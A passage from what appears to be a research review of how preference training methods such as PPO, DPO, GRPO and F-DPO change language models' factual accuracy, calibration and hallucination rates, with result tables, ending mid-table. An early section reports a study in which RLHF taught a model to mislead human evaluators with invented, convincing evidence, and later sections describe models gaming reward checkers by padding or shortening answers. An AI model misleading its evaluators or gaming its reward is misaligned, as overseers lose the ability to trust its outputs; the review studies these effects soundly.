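| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
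| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They probably also rejected more correct answers. About half the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers should alone have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6.

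Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing and its arguments more consistent. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the misleading answers, rather than PPO itself.

However, the reading experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o rated about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the story. When the critics reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the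 time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. They tested only this one setting and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming task was less affected by missing text, with roughly a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

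The original researchers defended their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They said that training software often cuts text and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check. But their own evaluators did have the passage, and a developer who knew that the reward model couldn't see it would normally fix this before training.

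The study is therefore poor evidence of how ordinary PPO affects reading comprehension, but better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the reward model has enough information to determine the answer. This is fairly common in chat about obscure facts, because an ordinary reward model has no access to sources and is limited to what it learned in training. When that is not enough, it can reward only how well an answer is argued.

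### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO in a more ordinary setup. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it on five preference datasets with each method. The PPO runs used a reward model trained on the same pairs that DPO learned from directly. The TruthfulQA score is the share of the model's own written answers that were both true and informative. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% on MMLU and 56.6% on TruthfulQA.

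| Preference data | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, PPO | TruthfulQA, DPO | TruthfulQA, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 55.3% | 55.1% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 55.4% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.2% | 54.9% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Nectar | 55.6% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 60.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 55.3% | 56.0% | 69.3% | 71.5% |

Neither method changed the MMLU score by more than 0.6 points, which is about what chance variation would produce. Scores were similar when the researchers ran DPO on a wider set of 14 datasets, all falling between 54.7% and 55.7%. This is good evidence that moderate preference training leaves a model's ability to recognise textbook facts intact, whichever method one uses.

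PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on TruthfulQA on average, but only about 1 point lower when the Nectar dataset is excluded. With UltraFeedback, PPO scored higher, so the preference data seem to matter more than the algorithm. PPO also did better at reasoning and coding, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points higher on average. A developer could improve chat quality by switching from DPO to PPO without a measurable loss on MMLU.

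A model can get worse even when its MMLU score holds steady, though. When Ivison and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model with PPO, its reasoning score was 40.6% with added mathematics and coding prompts and 60.8% without them. The MMLU scores differed by only 0.2 points. As with the Llama model trained with SimPO at a high learning rate, the damage was mostly in the text the model generated and barely showed in its multiple-choice score.

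### A comparison that favours DPO and KTO

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), however, compared four methods on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* and found DPO and KTO the most factual on prompts unlike the training data. The score is the share of answers that a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged at least as good as a reference answer.

The table gives results for text generated with little randomness in word choice. The judge scored factuality and conciseness separately. The scores in the last column come from a different program, which checks whether the original text supports a summary's claims.

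| Method | Factuality, AlpacaEval prompts | Factuality, harder instructions | Conciseness, harder instructions | Supported summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.0% | 75.8% | 56.5% | 83.0% |
| DPO | 63.4% | 82.7% | 31.1% | 82.8% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 83.9% | 44.0% | 82.9% |
| ORPO | 64.2% | 77.1% | 57.4% | 82.9% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 74.5% | 58.7% | 83.2% |

DPO and KTO score highest on factuality for the harder instructions but lowest on conciseness. The study defines factuality as accuracy and completeness, so its score can't separate the two, and a longer answer can be more complete while containing more false claims. In the summary test, which doesn't reward completeness, all the methods score within half a point of each other.

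The PPO figures are also uncertain. Another table in the same paper implies factuality scores of 65.7% and 84.2% for PPO on the same two tests, which would put it level with KTO. The corresponding conciseness score is only 18%. These numbers may come from a different PPO model that wrote much longer answers. If so, they are further evidence that the judge gives higher factuality scores to longer text.

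Janiak and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts on factuality 77.6% of the time, but the judge and the experts would agree 62.5% of the time if each passed three-quarters of answers at random. The experts also checked answers from four much stronger models, including the judge itself, rather than from the LLaMA-7B models in the comparison.

The judge's instructions also include a worrying example about the origin of the word "dish", in which the answer marked as factually better claims that "digestion" comes from "grass". The example may be a translation from Polish, in which the words for food, grass and digestion look alike. In English the etymology is invented, so the judge learns to prefer a confident but false answer.

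Differences in training may also have affected the result. The researchers tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the model's divergence low because higher divergence led to more needless refusals. They used a mixture of general and safety preferences to train with every method, so the ranking might change with other data. The evidence so far that DPO and KTO produce more factual models than PPO is weak. Counting true and false claims in the existing answers would be a much better test.

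### Confidence after training

Even if a model keeps its knowledge, training could make it worse at recognising which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Xie and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks, which included trivia questions, school mathematics and classification. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. For classification, they used the probability of the chosen label.

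They report two measures. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
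| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The abstract says that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but the results support this only in part. GRPO left discrimination unchanged and slightly reduced the calibration error. DPO lowered discrimination but also reduced the calibration error. Both methods look bad mainly in comparison with SFT. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much harm that earlier training did.

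There is a simple reason why SFT does better here. Suppose a model's answers to some kind of question are right 70% of the time, and it says "Yes, this is correct" with probability q. GRPO in this study gave a reward of 1 for a correct self-assessment and 0 for an incorrect one, so the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so the model maximises it by always saying "Yes". The SFT loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true rate. A 0-or-1 reward therefore pushes the model's confidence in "Yes" to 1 if "Yes" is correct more than half the time, and to 0 if it is correct less than half the time.

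The trivia results fit this closely. After GRPO, a group of answers that were right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 1%, while the next group, right 67% of the time, had 96%. The SFT model's confidence in similar groups was 46% and 64%. Before any of this training, the model had been almost certain of answers that were right only 34% of the time, so GRPO at least made the jump from low to high confidence happen at a more sensible level of accuracy.

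The study rewarded correct answers rather than answers that pleased a judge, so it provides little evidence about how ordinary preference training affects confidence. The DPO pairs were also unusual because the rejected answer for trivia and mathematics was an empty string. Training on these pairs teaches a model to give an answer, but not to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Training hardly changed the models' factual recall. Accuracy on trivia questions without supporting documents was 54.2% at the start, 54.4% after GRPO, 53.3% after DPO and 52.5% after SFT. SFT gave the best calibration but slightly lower recall. For many uses that would be a worthwhile exchange, because a model with graded confidence can abstain or look something up when its confidence is low. Xie and colleagues had the models search for documents only if their confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold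 from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions on which the SFT model searched from 2% to 84%. For the starting model, the share rose only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was rarely between those two thresholds.

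## Putting factual accuracy into preference pairs

The most direct way to make preference training reward accuracy is to change the labels. A developer can check the claims in two answers to the same prompt and mark the more accurate one as chosen. DPO then trains on these pairs as it would on any others. Most of the difficulty comes from other differences between the answers, such as length, style and whether the model knows the facts in them.

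### Labels from checked claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had Llama-1-7B write ten biographies of each of 296 people, then split the biographies into claims and labelled pairs of biographies in two ways. The first used FActScore to choose the biography with the larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia. The second needed no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. If 15 of the 20 answers placed a cellist's birth in Paris, the score was 0.75. This score measures the model's consistency, so a misconception that the model always repeats scores 1.

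The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer for Llama-2-7B, including results from a similar experiment on medical questions.

| Training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, Wikipedia labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
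| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

When the preference pairs were labelled using Wikipedia, the model's answers contained more true claims and fewer false ones, so they didn't improve just by making fewer claims. FActScore was used to label the pairs and to measure the result, which could have exaggerated the gain. But people who checked Llama-1's answers also found a large improvement. The share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers.

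Tian and colleagues report no chat win rates, but they used GPT-4 to compare tone. It rated answers from the model trained on Wikipedia labels as less conversational than the SFT model's for 31 of 40 Llama-1 prompts and 21 of 32 Llama-2 prompts. Some biographies generated after factuality training also gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

### When more accurate examples cause more errors

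Tian and colleagues' pairs contained only answers that a language model had written from memory. Chosen answers from a model that can look things up seem better, since they will be more accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *FLAME*, with biographies by Llama-2-7B.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
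| No preference training | – | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| The model's more accurate answers | Its less accurate answers | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| Written with retrieved documents | The model's own answers | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The answers written with retrieved documents had a precision of 55.4%, far higher than the model could achieve alone. Yet training the model to prefer them increased its false claims by more than half. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the answers containing facts the model didn't know. It could learn to write similarly detailed biographies, but had to invent the details. A correct label can therefore teach the model to make things up, which is a good reason to build factual pairs from the model's own answers.

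### Separating factual questions from other prompts

FLAME, a method by Lin and colleagues, has the model sort prompts into those that need a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. FLAME then treats the two groups differently at both stages of training.

In supervised fine-tuning, FLAME uses the model's own answers for factual prompts and human answers for the rest. For DPO, it keeps the ordinary preference pairs and adds a second set for factual prompts. A checker with access to documents scores the accuracy of four of the model's answers to each prompt, and the most and least accurate become the chosen and rejected answers. FLAME discards the pair if their helpfulness scores differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale, so that training doesn't reward accurate but unhelpful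 answers.

The table shows results for Llama-2-70B. The win rates are against the model in the second row on AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| SFT answers to factual prompts | DPO pairs | Win rate | Precision, biographies | True and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 and 26.8 |
| Human | Ordinary | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 and 35.0 |
| Human | Factual | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 and 23.9 |
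| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 and 30.3 |
| The model's own | Ordinary | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 and 28.7 |
| The model's own | Both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 and 28.5 |

Ordinary DPO made the model much better at chat and added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to the average biography. Training only on factual pairs raised precision but lost much of the gain in win rate. Some of that loss may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers, because these were about a fifth shorter than those from ordinary DPO. Using both kinds of pairs kept the chat gain, and the differences between 50% and 51.7% are within sampling error.

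The full method's precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher than the ordinary method's. Changing only the fine-tuning answers produced 4.0 of those points, so the preference pairs weren't the main cause of this gain. They mattered more on two broader sets of factual questions, where they accounted for about two-thirds of gains of 6 to 7 points. On one of those sets, AlpacaEval's factual prompts, ordinary DPO also raised precision, from 38.6% to 41.6%.

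When Lin and colleagues added factual pairs for every prompt instead of sorting the prompts first, precision on biographies rose by about 2 more points, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Swapped labels and a margin in F-DPO

FLAME needs a checker that extracts claims and searches for evidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* proposes a simpler method, F-DPO, which needs only a label h for each answer, where h is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated.

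The researchers started with Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and had GPT-4o mini label the answers. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. The balanced mixture had 45,000 pairs. One answer was factual and the other hallucinated in 20,000 of them, both were factual in 15,000, and both were hallucinated in 10,000.

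F-DPO makes two changes to ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. In the example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" would become the chosen answer even if the rater had preferred the sentence praising Sydney. It also adds a margin to the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [m − λ × (h_rejected − h_chosen)])

Here m is the gap between DPO's two log ratios, and λ sets the size of the margin. After the swap, the difference between the labels is 1 when only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise, so pairs with equal labels keep the ordinary DPO loss.

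The paper recommends a very large λ of 100. At β = 0.1, a pair with this margin starts at almost the maximum weight and still has 99.9% of it when m reaches 30, while a pair in ordinary DPO falls from 50% to about 5%. F-DPO therefore pushes factual pairs apart about twice as hard at the start and about 20 times as hard by that point. This looks risky, since Huang, Li and colleagues found that overly wide gaps reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy. The F-DPO results show no such drop, possibly because the researchers trained small added modules instead of all the model's weights.

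### What ordinary DPO and F-DPO did to seven models

The researchers compared F-DPO with ordinary DPO on held-out prompts. GPT-4o mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Hallucination rate before | After DPO | After F-DPO | Mean score before | After DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 7.80 | 7.90 | 8.84 |
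| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 | 5.26 | 6.14 | 7.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 | 6.95 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 5.01 | 5.02 | 5.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 8.00 | 8.04 | 8.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 7.50 | 7.10 | 7.30 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. It also raised the mean factuality score in two of those five, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, so whether these two became less factual depends on the measure used.

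Several of these changes are also small. Every rate is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests there were 500 test prompts. If so, the increase for Qwen2.5-14B is only four answers. Among the increases, only those for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B reach about twice the standard error, while the fall for Qwen3-8B is about four times the standard error. Averaged over the seven models, the rate was 0.220 before DPO and 0.221 after it. The results are fair evidence that ordinary DPO can make some models less factual, but they don't show that it usually does.

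The training data also limit the comparison. The researchers balanced the pairs by factuality label before swapping any, which partly determined the share of chosen answers that were false in the ordinary DPO data. That share may be different in typical preference data.

F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than ordinary DPO in all seven models, with an average of 0.116. It also had a lower rate than the starting model in all but Gemma-2-2B. For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The average rates were 0.413 for DPO and 0.292 for F-DPO, with standard errors below 0.01, so the advantage for this model isn't due to a lucky run.

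They tested the two changes separately on five of the models. The average rate was 0.200 with ordinary DPO, 0.163 with swapping alone, 0.131 with the margin alone and 0.079 with both. The margin helps even with the misordered pairs still in the data, because they barely affect training. For an unswapped pair with a false chosen answer, the label difference is −1, so the formula adds 100 to m instead of subtracting it, and the loss is close to zero. The margin alone therefore has much the same effect as deleting the misordered pairs and emphasising the correctly ordered ones.

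### Helpfulness and the reliance on one judge

GPT-4o mini also rated helpfulness from 0 to 10. On the held-out Skywork prompts, F-DPO raised this score for all seven models, compared with both the starting model and ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval's prompts, five models stayed within 0.05 points of their starting scores, while Llama-3.2-1B rose from 7.30 to 7.60 and Qwen3-8B fell from 8.21 to 8.00. This suggests that F-DPO mostly preserved helpfulness, but these ratings can't be compared with FLAME's win rates.

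F-DPO's advantage in factuality is also much smaller on AlpacaEval's prompts. The average hallucination rate there was 3.5% for the starting models, 4.5% after ordinary DPO and 3.1% after F-DPO. F-DPO raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 1.7% to 3.0% on these prompts, but cut it from 42.4% to 8.4% on Skywork's. The starting model also scored far lower for helpfulness on Skywork's prompts (4.76) than on AlpacaEval's, so F-DPO may have fixed unfinished or badly formatted answers as well as false ones.

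The most serious weakness is that GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it wrongly rejects some kinds of answer, F-DPO trains the model to avoid them, and GPT-4o mini then grades this as an improvement. Under its labelling instructions, vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers also count as hallucinated.

The factuality scores seem to reflect good behaviour as well as accuracy. In one example, the prompt was a request for help bypassing an agency's encryption. The judge gave the ordinary DPO model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts, and gave the F-DPO model's refusal a 9. The compliant answer contained hardly any factual claims, so some of the measured gain in factuality may come from refusing harmful requests more often.

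Two checks partly answer this concern. On a sample of answers, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8. On TruthfulQA's MC1 questions, which need no judge, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. F-DPO's gain is substantial, but TruthfulQA is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary facts. Checking the AlpacaEval answers claim by claim against web sources would be more convincing.

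Another way to reduce dependence on one judge is to require several to agree. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) scored pairs of summaries with two automatic measures and kept only the pairs on which both preferred the same summary, which was at least 60% of them. The summaries in each pair usually had nearly the same wording, so there was little difference in style to learn. On a third measure, not used for labelling, the consistency of Llama-3.2-3B's news summaries with their source articles rose from 86.1 to 88.7. When only one measure was used for labelling, the score sometimes fell. This tests faithfulness to a document rather than knowledge of the world, but the same filter could be applied to factual labels.

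### Training on single sentences

A single label for a whole answer is crude because it covers true and false sentences alike. If a chosen biography has four true sentences and one false one, DPO makes all five more likely. It also makes a true sentence less likely when that sentence appears in a rejected biography alongside three false ones.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling every sentence true or false. When it computes the loss, it ignores false sentences in the chosen answer and true ones in the rejected answer. In this example, training would raise the probability of the four true sentences in the chosen answer, lower that of the three false ones in the rejected answer, and ignore the other two. The method also drops pairs in which the chosen answer has no true sentences or the rejected answer has no false ones.

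This correction is sensible, but it needs a reliable label for each sentence. When Lin and colleagues tried in FLAME to score only the sentences that made factual claims, leaving out remarks such as "Of course", precision on biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%. They suspect their sentence classifier made too many mistakes. That classifier decided which sentences to check rather than which were true, but errors in Mask-DPO's labels could do similar damage.

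### Cancelling differences in style

Even when the labels are right, DPO learns every consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (September 2026) studies an extreme case. The researchers continued pretraining a model on text about new facts, then built preference pairs with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. The model already knew many of the facts, so in one experiment 85% of the rejected answers were correct. Ordinary DPO would make even the correct ones less likely, because they weren't written in the style of the reference answers.

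In their method, a judge first decides whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, training proceeds as usual. If it is correct, the method reverses the pair, so that the model's own answer becomes the chosen one, and multiplies the pair's loss by

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. Suppose two pairs in five differ in fact and three only in style. Then p is 0.4 and w is 2/3. The two factual pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push it away with a strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2. The pushes on style cancel, while the push against false answers remains.

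The cancellation is exact only on average, at the start of training, and if the difference in style is about the same in every pair. The method also lowers the probability of correct reference answers in the reversed pairs. To limit side effects, the researchers added a penalty that keeps the model's correct answers from becoming less likely. They also left the end-of-answer token out of the comparison, because the model repeated itself endlessly when it was included.

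They tested the method on AToKE, a set of questions whose right answers depend on the period asked about. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88.5% after the extra pretraining, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% after the new method. Ordinary DPO also lowered the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Such a large difference is strong evidence that DPO can suppress correct knowledge when most of the rejected answers are true, although each result comes from a single run.

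The gain was smaller on multiple-choice questions about long stories, which the model had to answer from memory. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training, at most 56.5% with ordinary DPO and at most 59.2% with the new method. A version of DPO that corrects only for length reached 57.3%, so length explains part of the problem. But the model trained with the new method wrote about 200 words of recalled evidence before choosing an option, while the length-corrected model wrote two words. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which Calderon and colleagues found helps models recall facts.

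None of these tests measured chat quality. The method also doesn't apply directly to ordinary preference data, where a difference in style may be what the rater cared about. F-DPO keeps the rater's choice when both answers are factual, which is probably better for a chat assistant.

### How factual labels can teach brevity

The more accurate answer in a pair is often the shorter or vaguer one, so training on factual labels can teach a model to say less. In FLAME, biographies from the model trained only on factual pairs were 22% shorter than those from ordinary DPO. Training on Tian and colleagues' confidence labels removed most of the false claims from Llama-2's biographies, but also some true ones.

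A reader would want a model to say less when it knows less, but not to say less about everything. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, Lin and colleagues' ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of a well-known actor.

Judges tend to penalise omissions. In summarisation experiments by Ye and colleagues, ChatGPT preferred the more consistent Llama summaries to the original model's only 42% of the time for news and 43% for Reddit posts. The researchers asked for its reasons and found that it favoured summaries with more detail.

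Labels can take detail into account. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) marked an answer as good if its F1@100, which combines precision with the number of true claims, was above 0.75. An answer with 80% precision needs about 71 true claims to pass, and one consisting of a single true claim scores 0.02. They trained with KTO, which doesn't need pairs, and added a sentence-level version that marked a sentence as good only if evidence supported every claim in it. They also mixed in ordinary preference data.

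| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | False claims per answer | MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 67 → 135 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 15 → 28 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 122 → 133 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 34 → 29 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Gemma's precision rose slightly, but its answers became twice as long and contained nearly twice as many false claims. Llama did better, making more true claims and fewer false ones with no loss in its chat rating. Every test prompt asked for as many details as possible, so these counts don't show how long the models' ordinary answers became. Huang and Chen could move the model towards precision or recall by mixing labels based on each. Developers still have to decide how much extra detail justifies an additional error.

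### Whether the gains carry over to new topics

Developers can check only a small share of the facts that users ask about, so factual training is useful mainly if it carries over to other subjects. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,800 pairs of biographies labelled with FActScore, then tested it on three other tasks. One task consists of questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The last column shows the results when they added pairs about single facts.

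| Test | Before | After DPO on biographies | With single-fact pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision | 86.4% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Other open-ended questions, precision | 69.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| False premises, accuracy | 82.9% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Short factual questions, accuracy | 74.3% | 70.2% | 77.3% |

Training on accurate biographies improved the model's biographies but made it far more likely to accept a false premise. The result again depends on the starting model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same kind of training instead raised accuracy on false premises from 23.0% to 36.2%, while accuracy on short questions fell by 3 points.

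Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training was too superficial to affect other tasks. They found that it changed the preferred token about a third as often on other open-ended questions as on biographies. But they measured this on Llama-2 and not on the false-premise questions, and the 27-point fall in Llama-3 shows that its behaviour did change. More likely, training on biographies, where every prompt names a real person and asks for facts, taught Llama-3 to answer without questioning the prompt.

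The single-fact pairs came from asking the model repeatedly whether a claim from a biography was true. If its answers varied, a correct answer became the chosen response and an incorrect one became the rejected response. Adding these pairs repaired the loss on short questions but less than half of the loss on false premises. Adding more biography pairs didn't help. In Llama-2, accuracy on short questions fell sharply as the number of pairs grew.

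Transfer seems easier between topics than between tasks. Huang and Chen trained Gemma-2B on half of their 38 topics and tested it on the same kind of question about the other half. Compared with training on general preference data alone, factual labels raised F1@100 by 7 points on the training topics and by 4 on the new ones. *Mask-DPO* similarly found that adding topics to the training data helped more than adding questions about the same topics. A developer with a limited budget for fact-checking should therefore spread it over many subjects and several kinds of question, including some with false premises.

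## Putting factual accuracy into the reward of online training

Factual preference pairs start to go out of date as soon as training begins, because the checker scored only answers written before training and not the mistakes the model makes later. In online training, the checker can score each answer as the model writes it, though the model may also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

Two groups have included factual accuracy in the reward for online training on long answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded an answer only if a checker found no errors in it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, used a reward that combined the share of supported claims with a judgement of overall quality.

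### Three rewards for one model

Chen, Asai and colleagues took real users' prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept those that called for facts. They trained Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, with GRPO under three different rewards: a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10; VeriScore, which measures the share of claims that evidence supports; and an all-or-nothing check against web pages. For comparison, they also tried fine-tuning on the most accurate of eight answers, and DPO on pairs of answers that differed in accuracy but little in length.

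| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| SFT, most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO, factual pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

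Of these rewards, the quality rating is the closest to ordinary preference training. Training on it made long answers less accurate, raised the win rate by only 0.3 points, and lowered the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 92.8% to 88.1%. However, it slightly reduced wrong answers to short questions. Qwen3-4B also made more false claims in long answers and gave fewer wrong short ones. A judge that rates thorough answers highly may encourage a model to add doubtful details to a biography, while a question with a one-word answer leaves little room for them. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

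Rewarding the share of supported claims made the model much more accurate but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.5 points. The researchers blame continuous rewards in general, because models can raise them with irrelevant or trivially true statements. This explanation may be too broad. The reward they describe has no term for relevance, which mattered a great deal in Meta's experiment. The loss was also only 3.3 points for Qwen3-4B, which they trained with a KL penalty three times as strong.

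### How the all-or-nothing check works

For each prompt, the researchers searched Google before training, using the answer already in WildChat as the query, and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a search program picks the eight passages from these pages that are most similar to the model's new answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the answer against the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't, so a claim that no passage mentions doesn't lower the reward. Checking the whole answer at once is two to four times as fast as checking it claim by claim.

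This reward removes the incentive to pad answers. Suppose an answer has ten claims, six of them true. Adding ten obviously true claims would raise its precision from 60% to 80%, but its all-or-nothing reward would stay at 0.

However, rewarding an answer only if all its claims are true creates a strong incentive to be brief. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a ten-claim answer passes 60% of the time and a 50-claim answer only 8%. Adding a claim can't improve the odds, so the reward itself doesn't favour informative answers, and only the KL penalty does.

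As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β). When r is either 0 or 1 and β is small, failing answers have almost no probability, and passing answers keep their probabilities relative to one another. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limit the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to answers that pass. Even this model would write shorter answers. If the starting model wrote ten-claim and 50-claim answers equally often, 89% of the filtered model's answers would have ten claims.

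Qwen3-8B's biographies became shorter, and almost all the claims they lost were false. The average biography went from 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct, to 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. Dropping claims at random would have left only about four correct ones. The model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 also became shorter, but the raw win rate hardly changed (59.4% before and 59.3% after).

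When Chen, Asai and colleagues compared KL penalty strengths, a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, and 0.003 prevented this. However, their main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001, and only the run on Qwen3-4B used 0.003. The comparison may have used the smaller model, in which case a safe setting for one model can be too weak for another. A developer wouldn't notice the problem from the reward, because short answers that say little receive the maximum reward.

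An all-or-nothing reward also wastes many samples. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers in a group, so it learns nothing when all eight answers fail. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail on about 66% of prompts. *SEVA* (2026) describes the same problem in training a fact-checking model and gives partial credit to avoid it. The all-or-nothing check therefore suits prompts that the model already answers without error fairly often.

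### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Under the all-or-nothing check, "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1, as much as a correct answer. Other rewards for short questions give abstaining less than a correct answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 0.1 for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer. KnowRL, one of five factuality methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. From these values we can work out how confident a model should be before it answers if the only aim is to maximise reward.

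| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
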